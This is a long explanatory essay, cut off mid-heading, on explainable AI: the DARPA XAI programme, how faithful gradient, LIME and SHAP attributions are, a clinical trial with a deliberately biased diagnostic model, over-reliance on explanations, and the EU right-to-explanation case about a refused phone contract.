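DARPA had intended to test the teams' systems on common problems in the second phase, and had warned in its call against "a unique, tailored problem for each research project". The evaluators soon decided they would learn more from a variety of problems, and eventually scored the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This probably improved the studies, but a sound study could score well even if the explanations it tested didn't work. Without common problems, it was also hard to compare a heat map from one team with a causal model from another.

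The psychology team was supposed to build a computational model of explanation. DARPA wanted to use it to predict how well the other teams' explanations would work, then check the predictions against those teams' results each year. The retrospective calls this "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, which helped researchers decide what to measure. Designers still could not calculate whether an explanation would help, so they had to test it on people.

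### From the end user to the regulator

The audience for explainable AI began to widen within months of the programme's launch. In his November 2017 update, Gunning listed transport, medicine, finance and law as areas that needed it, alongside security and the military. He also reproduced fourteen press headlines from that year, including one about research on "Explainable AI" at the software company Oracle. Some of the articles had little to do with DARPA, so they are better evidence that interest in the subject had spread than that the programme was responsible.

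By 2021 Turek's list of users included developers, experts who test and evaluate systems, commanders, service members, policymakers and regulators. Developers would use explanations to refine a system, while end users would use them to make decisions and justify them afterwards. Policymakers and regulators needed to know that patterns of decisions were defensible and met legal requirements. The programme also produced work for people other than the original end user. Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, developed a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers when a particular trigger appears in an image. Finding them is a task for a developer or an inspector, and it has little in common with helping an analyst decide whether to believe a report about two trucks. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated systems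 alone.

The retrospective concludes that there is no universal solution because different users require different explanations. It gives the example of a doctor explaining a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a medical review board. In 2016 DARPA had told applicants not to worry about tailoring explanations to users' expertise. This was a reasonable way to keep a research programme manageable, but it became inadequate when the audience changed. The programme largely kept its original measures, which could show whether an operator predicted a system's behaviour or performed better with it, but not whether a regulator could establish that its decisions were lawful. Turek reports that users trusted a system significantly more when they could give it advice, a finding from Berkeley's work on driving. But the programme's stated aim was appropriate trust, so this increase was an improvement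 only if the system deserved it.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues describe the programme as a catalyst for research inside and outside it. As its managers and evaluator, they had an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable. The programme paid for machine-learning researchers to work with psychologists, had them test explanations on thousands of people, and left a public collection of software and papers. It also attached the name "explainable AI" to debugging a game-playing program, teaching people about birds, calibrating an analyst's trust and satisfying a regulator. Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. User studies of any size also could not establish whether a heat map was faithful to the model behind it, because that requires experiments on the model.

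## Heat maps and feature scores tested against the models they explain

The developer whose heat map highlights the shadow of a bridge wants to know whether the shadow made her model brake. That question concerns the map's faithfulness rather than its usefulness. The answer depends partly on how the software calculated the map's scores, because common methods such as gradients, LIME and Shapley values each define "importance" differently.

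### Three ways to score an input

A gradient map shows how much the model's output S would change if each pixel x changed very slightly, measured by the derivative ∂S/∂x. If a model adds three times one input to twice another, the scores are 3 and 2 whatever the input values. A neural network's gradients vary from image to image and describe only the effects of small changes to each image. They can therefore miss an important feature when the output is already at its maximum. If the shadow has pushed the car's braking output that high, making the shadow slightly lighter barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero, even though the car would have driven on without the shadow.

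A variant called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a reference image, usually a black one, and turning it into the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradients over these steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and reference values.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, an example of what DARPA called model induction. For an image, LIME greys out random sets of patches, records the model's output each time and fits a simple model to the results. The explanation is the simple model that solves this problem:

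ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

- **f** is the model, **x** is the case, and **g** is a candidate explanation from a set **G** of simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums, with one weight for each patch or word. "Argmin" picks the candidate with the smallest total.
- **πₓ** measures closeness to the original. An image with one grey patch counts for more than an image that is almost entirely grey.
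- **L** measures how badly g imitates f. For each altered image, LIME squares the difference between their outputs and multiplies it by πₓ, then adds up the results.
- **Ω** is a penalty for complexity. It is infinite if the explanation has more than a chosen number of patches or words, so in practice it sets a limit on length.

LIME therefore finds the best simple approximation available, which may still be poor. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of patches could explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", since every patch is sepia. The user can at least estimate how poor the approximation is from the size of L.

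Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies them to a model's inputs. The score of input j is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and S is any set of inputs that leaves out j. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have reference values. The second bracket is the change in output when j takes its real value too. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The score is therefore j's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added.

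### How a reference reverses a ranking

Imagine a lender's model with two inputs, debt (A) and missed payments (B), whose output is the probability that a borrower will default.

| Debt | No missed payments | Several missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for an applicant with heavy debt and several missed payments, and 0.1 for a reference customer with neither. With the applicant's debt alone the output is 0.5, and with the missed payments alone it is 0.2. Debt adds 0.4 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.5) and 0.7 if it comes second (from 0.2 to 0.9), so its score is the average, 0.55. Missed payments add 0.1 or 0.4 and score 0.25. The scores sum to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for the applicant and the reference. Debt appears to matter more than twice as much as missed payments.

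If the reference is instead a customer with moderate debt and no missed payments, the first three outputs become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Debt adds 0.2 or 0.1, for an average score of 0.15, while missed payments add 0.5 or 0.4, for an average of 0.45. Missed payments now appear three times as important as debt, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

Both calculations are correct. One compares the applicant with somebody who has no debt, and the other with somebody who has a fair amount, so debt explains less of the result. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point about integrated gradients, where an "important" variable may just be the one whose value differs most from the reference. A lender that preferred to blame a refusal on missed payments rather than debt could choose a reference applicant with a fair amount of debt.

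According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the scores. SHAP usually fills in the missing values by drawing from a set of background cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that a different background set changes the quantity the software estimates, and that random sampling adds further variation. Data preparation can also matter. In an experiment on income data reported in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), researchers grouped ages into five or ten bands. For some individuals, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking.

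### Scrambling the network

A developer can know exactly which question a method addresses and still get a map that has little to do with her model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heat map.)

The weight randomisation test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working down, and compared the new maps with the original. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. The label randomisation test shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those from a properly trained network. The network trained on shuffled labels could only guess on new images. If someone assigned diagnoses to medical scans at random and the explanation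 stayed the same, it had never explained how the scans related to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. This variant of the gradient method discards negative values on the way back through the network and tends to produce attractive pictures. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed.

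With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image can show through even when the gradients are noise. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and its pictures closely resembled some of the heat maps.

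Two replies disputed how much the tests had established. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. When a handwritten digit is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so two similar maps may both be right. They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests, and in the paired photographs it highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon.

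Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how the test scores maps and how it scrambles the model. Pure noise scores very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Gradient maps are rather noisy, which may have helped them pass. Scrambling only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. They also cite work in which integrated gradients passed once researchers kept the plus and minus signs.

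Binder and colleagues also had evidence in favour of guided backpropagation, which did substantially better than plain gradients in an occlusion test. In this kind of test, researchers cover the regions with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. Binder and colleagues covered them with a blurred copy of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods in such tests is highly sensitive to what covers the regions, so the problem of choosing a reference affects the tests as well as the explanations.

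The replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation as a method, but they don't show that the maps in the original experiment were useful. If a map looks much the same for a trained network and a random one, a developer can't use it to find out what the trained network has learned, even if the map is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a debugging tool must depend on the model, but worry that the test is too easy to pass.

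### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a map that depends on the model may not let anyone predict the model's behaviour. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference. It is linear if each input's score depends on that input's own effect whenever the model just adds up separate effects. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite in their favour.

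Suppose a loan model has one input, income, and the chance of approval is 0.2 at the reference income and 0.6 at the applicant's. Completeness requires income to score 0.4, whether the chance of approval is still rising at the applicant's income or peaked at a slightly lower income and is now falling. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

The theorem generalises this. Pick any behaviour near the case and any score. If the class of models is flexible enough, it contains a model with both, because a model can bend elsewhere to produce the required score. Somebody who has only the score therefore cannot reliably distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. For any rule she adopts, her guaranteed rates of correct answers satisfy

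specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rate when the model behaves in one way and sensitivity the rate when it behaves in the other. A coin toss does equally well.

This is a worst-case guarantee over many possible models, and the methods might work better on a model produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well each method showed whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

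The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the scores recover correctly, or to the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Nor does it show that the software miscalculated, since 0.4 is the correct measure of how far the applicant is from the reference. People can still find out how a model behaves by running it repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether it responds to small changes in ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That is practical for a watermark in the corner of an X-ray, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

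### When methods disagree

Practitioners often notice a problem when two explanation methods give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six methods on four datasets and eight models and reports that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

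Two methods can disagree and both be correct because they can measure different things. In the lending example, a gradient would measure the effect of slightly more debt, whereas a Shapley value compares the applicant's debt with a reference. But a developer who tries several methods and keeps the map that fits her suspicion has not tested that suspicion.

Scores can also change when a company retrains its model on the same data. Suppose a lender records income both before and after tax. The two figures carry almost the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, while another produces an equally accurate model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that when inputs overlap in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It proposes averaging the scores over many models, which makes them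 more stable but no longer ranks the overlapping inputs against each other. The average suits a scientist who wants to know what good models tend to use, but it is less help to a rejected applicant, because her rejection came from a single model.

### Used by the model, or related to the outcome

A score can be faithful to the model and still lead people to a false conclusion about the world. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses an example based on earlier work by Haufe and colleagues. One input, x₁, is the signal plus noise, and the other, x₂, is the same noise alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because it has no relationship with the signal but improves the prediction by cancelling the noise.

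For example, suppose a hospital weighs patients in their wheelchairs. The scale shows the combined weight of the patient and the chair (x₁), and a label gives the weight of the chair (x₂). Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives the patient's weight. If heavier patients don't tend to have heavier chairs, the label alone doesn't help estimate a patient's weight.

The gradient scores are 1 for the scale reading and −1 for the chair's weight. Shapley values also give the chair a large score. If the average patient weighs 70 kg and the average chair 15 kg, then for a 70 kg patient in a 20 kg chair, the scale reading scores +5 and the chair −5 relative to those averages. These scores describe the model accurately. If the hospital lost the chair's label and assumed an average chair, it would record the patient's weight as 75 kg instead of 70 kg.

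*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which various methods failed to reject suppressors that the researchers had planted. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats this as a failure of many popular methods, on the grounds that an important input should have a statistical relationship with the outcome. Whether it is a failure depends on the question. A developer needs to know that her model relies on the chair's weight, because a mislabeled chair will produce a wrong answer. But a researcher who ran the same method on brain scans might mistake a region that records only scanner noise for a sign of disease and publish it. Advice about how to change an outcome can go wrong in the same way, since entering a heavier chair lowers the model's estimate without changing the person's weight.

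Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, separates questions about the data, the model and the individual decision, and argues that all of them are questions about causes. A developer can find out what a model uses by changing its inputs and running it again. But finding out what affects a disease or a debt requires studying patients or borrowers, and experiments on the model can't replace that. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors mislead people in practice, because outside a simulation nobody knows in advance which inputs are suppressors.

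### A fault that the scores exposed

Even a severe critique such as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* grants that explanation tools are useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues give a good example, a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly sorted 94% of the messages held back for testing, which would have pleased most developers. But LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject.

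The researchers then checked the data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the archive that was also present in the test messages. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version without many of the misleading words scored lower on the newsgroups, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the websites. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning read the explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant. The classifier generalised much better after three rounds, and each participant's series of rounds took just under 11 minutes in total.

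In this case, the explanation could be checked. LIME pointed to a possible fault, a simple word count supported it, and the websites showed that the fault mattered. The developer of the braking car can proceed in the same way. If the map highlights the bridge's shadow, she can edit the shadow out of the frame and see whether the car still brakes. If it does, the shadow was not necessary for the braking, and she has lost an afternoon to the test.

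Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves is weaker evidence. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations of its predictions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had planted the fault, and answering the same questions twice may have made the students more suspicious.

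### Conditions for trusting a score

The newsgroup researchers had the model and its data. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) investigated what an outsider can learn from only a list of scores. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given its output for one case. An explanation rules out some of these functions, and the researchers call it informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original set.

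By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function's slope at one point puts almost no limit on its values a short distance away. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curves are gentle enough, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees are shallow. The developer can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the case. Ribeiro and colleagues' own check on LIME fits this pattern. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered, but they tested it on models that used no more than ten features for any one case, because only then did they know which features mattered.

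Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single decisions are meaningless unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. Their conclusion is convincing for a regulator or an applicant who cannot run the model, but it is too strong for a developer, who can use a score as a lead and then test it, as in the "Posting" example.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a checkable definition of faithfulness. The user names a set of changes to the input and a margin of error, and the scores must predict the effects of those changes within that margin. Gradients often fail to do this because they describe smaller changes than the ones people care about. The changes must also be valid, and methods that blank out parts of the input fail this requirement because they give the model something unlike its normal data.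 A car's network may never have been trained on images of a flat grey rectangle on a road and could well treat one as an obstacle, so a developer testing the effect of a shadow would do better to replace it with sunlit tarmac.

The geoscience researchers tried a similar remedy on a small chaotic system, filling in missing values with real states close to the one they wanted to explain. The explanation changed with this reference, though they do not claim that the reference is better. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore publish its reference too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) supplies a reporting checklist and warns against reading the scores as causal effects, because that requires assumptions, rarely stated, about how the data arose.

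In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 70.6% used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques between them. The most common goals were increasing trust and understanding patterns in data, at 58.8% each, though suppressors make attribution risky for understanding patterns. When choosing a method, 52.9% were guided by ease of use or good documentation, but only 29.4% by rigorous research. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. About three-quarters still found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, although Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more likely to take part.

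## Clinicians given explanations from a biased diagnostic model

A heat map can correctly show that a model relies on the wrong thing, and the person using the model may still follow its advice. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians would follow such advice in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which *JAMA* published in December 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians could review the reasoning. That review protects patients only if clinicians reject the advice when they see bad reasoning.

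### Three planted faults

In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed an online survey. Each read nine vignettes, which were short case descriptions with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which means their lungs could not keep the oxygen or carbon dioxide in their blood at safe levels. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and more than one could be.

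According to The Hospitalist, clinicians diagnosed the first two patients alone to give the researchers a baseline, then six with predictions from an AI model, and a final one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive only the predictions.

The model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. For three of the six patients it was a standard model, and for the other three it had a planted fault. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the faults, of which each clinician encountered only one:

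- a high score for pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older
- a high score for heart failure whenever the patient's body mass index was 30 or more
- a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray

A model could learn faults like these from its training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on that data could learn to treat being female as a sign of low risk.

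Whenever a score was above 50, clinicians saw an explanation in the form of a GradCAM heat map laid over the X-ray. In one patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map highlighted clinically relevant areas of the lung. To create the age fault, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered the fault obvious and had expected clinicians to notice it and stop relying on the predictions.

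### What happened to accuracy

The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate at baseline. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other accuracy figures, shown here with the change from baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

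Compared with their accuracy with no AI, clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they saw the biased model's predictions with heat maps and by 11.3 points when they saw the predictions alone. People often quote the 9.1-point fall, which can wrongly suggest that the explanations caused it. The 2.2-point difference, about a fifth of the loss, was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that the maps helped against the biased model, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

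Without explanations, most of the loss in clinicians' accuracy was in specificity, the rate at which they correctly rule out a disease, and explanations did little to restore it. This is consistent with the model's faults, all of which made it report a disease too often. On a ward, clinicians would end up giving antibiotics to elderly patients who did not have pneumonia.

The clinicians answered a web survey, and no real patient's health depended on their answers. They were also younger than average, and each saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. But they would not necessarily check more carefully in a hospital. In an editorial accompanying the trial, Rohan Khera and his co-authors warned that the usual time pressures would probably make such errors worse.

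### What the clinician has to notice

A heat map shows where in the X-ray the model found something, but not what it found. A clinician who sees highlighted collarbones has to work out that bones look different in old age, that the model may be using age, and that age alone doesn't justify diagnosing pneumonia. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they might easily have thought a strange heat map was imprecise rather than a sign of bias.

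Spotting the bad reason doesn't settle the diagnosis either, because an 85-year-old may have pneumonia even if the explanation highlights the collarbones. The clinician still has to use the symptoms and the X-ray to make the diagnosis the model was supposed to help with.

These faults were also unusually easy to see. But if a model uses the right part of the lung and misclassifies fluid from a failing heart as an infection, its explanation map may look the same as it would for a correct diagnosis. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice simply because the explanation does not conflict with what she already believes. If the explanation also makes her more confident, it is worse than having no explanation.

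Many people don't study explanations closely. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes an observational study in which expert board gamers used an AI assistant. Many did not really engage with its recommendations, and adding explanations did not help because they typically did not engage with those either.

### More trust and worse decisions

Suppose a model advises a clinician on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 80 right. Because each diagnosis has only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice. The figures below are invented.

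| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 68 | 74 |
| Right advice, rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 14 | 4 |
| **All advice accepted** | **74** | **90** |
| **All correct decisions** | **82** | **78** |

With explanations, the clinician accepts six more pieces of good advice and ten more pieces of bad advice. A researcher who measured only her trust, or how often she agreed with the model, would record an improvement, though she now makes four more mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. Reliance is appropriate only when the values in the first and fourth rows are high, and average trust doesn't show whether they are.

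The Michigan heat maps did not have this effect, since accuracy was slightly higher with them even when the model was biased. But the effect does seem to occur in experiments reviewed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In these experiments, people and the AI were about equally good at the task, and explanations appeared to make people accept more of the AI's predictions, both correct and incorrect.

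A study that never includes bad advice can miss the problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but all the advice in the study was correct, so only the first two rows of the table could change. A benefit is also hard to interpret when the model is much more accurate than its users. Someone who would get 70 of the 100 diagnoses right alone could get 80 right by accepting all of the model's advice without reading the explanations.

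### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Vasconcelos and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong predictions that people accept. They argue that it is avoidable, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI might estimate the calories in a photographed meal and list the ingredients as its explanation, but the user would still have to estimate the calories in each ingredient.

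Five studies with 731 people tested this account. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance, and in an exploratory analysis, people's answers were also more accurate. Solving a maze that large is hard, but following a line and checking whether it crosses a wall is fairly easy. When the researchers wrote out the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which was tedious to follow, over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation.

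In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This is good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. The user can confirm the answer by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, without knowing how the AI found it. A clinician can't confirm a diagnosis from a heat map in this way, because the map can look right when the diagnosis is wrong, and vice versa. Some medical advice is easier to check. If a program warns that two of a patient's drugs interact dangerously and names them, the clinician can check the chart and a reference book in a minute or two.

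Designers can also try to force people to think, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, such measures reduced reliance on both wrong and correct predictions, so performance did not improve overall. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### Hiding the bad advice

If clinicians can't be relied on to spot bad predictions, a hospital might try to withhold them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases, this time looking mainly at treatment. When the model's prediction was wrong, some clinicians saw it as usual. Others instead saw a message that the model "defers to you", along with its predictions for the patient's other possible diseases.

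Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's inaccurate predictions, on conditions it tended to get wrong. Hiding those predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy. It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made, as those who saw a message in place of a prediction left a patient's disease untreated more often. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

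The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that a hidden prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition. Perhaps some still took a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure. The test also gave the method an advantage, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the filter imperfect. A hospital would have to guess which predictions were wrong.

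### Evidence for the clinician's own ideas

Miller proposes changing what the machine provides, and illustrates the change with two imaginary friends who are both good at difficult decisions. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, because it explains why its recommendation is right but offers little help to someone who suspects another answer is better.

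His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, resembles Prudence. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The program narrows them to three without recommending one, and the doctor chooses which to explore. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program shows her the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). She can then do the same for melanoma.

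Miller bases this on research showing that experts tend to start with a hunch and then look for evidence. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Those who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A program that makes a recommendation makes that harder, because it supplies the conclusion and usually only the evidence in its favour.

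Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale, and that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that uses his framework, adds that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. At one of Miller's talks, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, but they had not yet been asked to do the extra work. Withholding the answer also gives up accuracy when the model is good. In the Michigan trial, the standard model's predictions improved accuracy even without explanations.

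Early tests of the proposal have had mixed results. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which people used six features to classify houses as low, medium or high priced. Those who received evidence for and against each option made better decisions than those who received recommendations, and took no longer.

Kornowicz's own experiment found no such gain. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. Their bonus depended on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores were better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and 0.64 if not. One group worked alone, and the others received a recommendation, evidence,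 both, or evidence that appeared only when they clicked a button to see points for or against. The last arrangement was closest to Miller's proposal, but it did not significantly improve decisions, and participants used the evidence only superficially.

The button may partly explain the difference, since Le and colleagues displayed some evidence by default. Kornowicz's participants were also laypeople choosing between two answers, so they had little chance to use expert hunches or narrow down the options. The result is a reason to be cautious about Miller's assumption that people will look for evidence if they are in control, but it is weaker evidence of what a dermatologist would do.

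Medical images pose another difficulty, because a program has to turn pixels into evidence that a doctor can recognise. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that does this for skin cancer, using named visual concepts and a measure of how strongly each one supports or counts against a diagnosis. A biased model could still supply biased evidence. If the Michigan model had worked this way, it might have listed "aged 85" as evidence for pneumonia. A clinician could at least read that poor reason directly instead of having to infer it from a highlighted collarbone.

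## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

A clinician can ignore a model's advice if she sees a bad reason behind it, but a customer whom a model has turned down has to persuade somebody else to change the decision. Since 2018, European law has given such customers a right to some of the information they need to do that. How much they could demand was unclear until the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

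### Two pictures of one customer

The woman is called CK in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C‑203/22. A mobile operator refused to sign or extend her contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency then called Bisnode. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

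The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in the calculation. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had met its obligations, and CK challenged that decision in court.

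The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

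CK had good reason to want a check. The information she received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. If so, even a clear explanation of that score would have been useless to her, because the score played no part in the refusal.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

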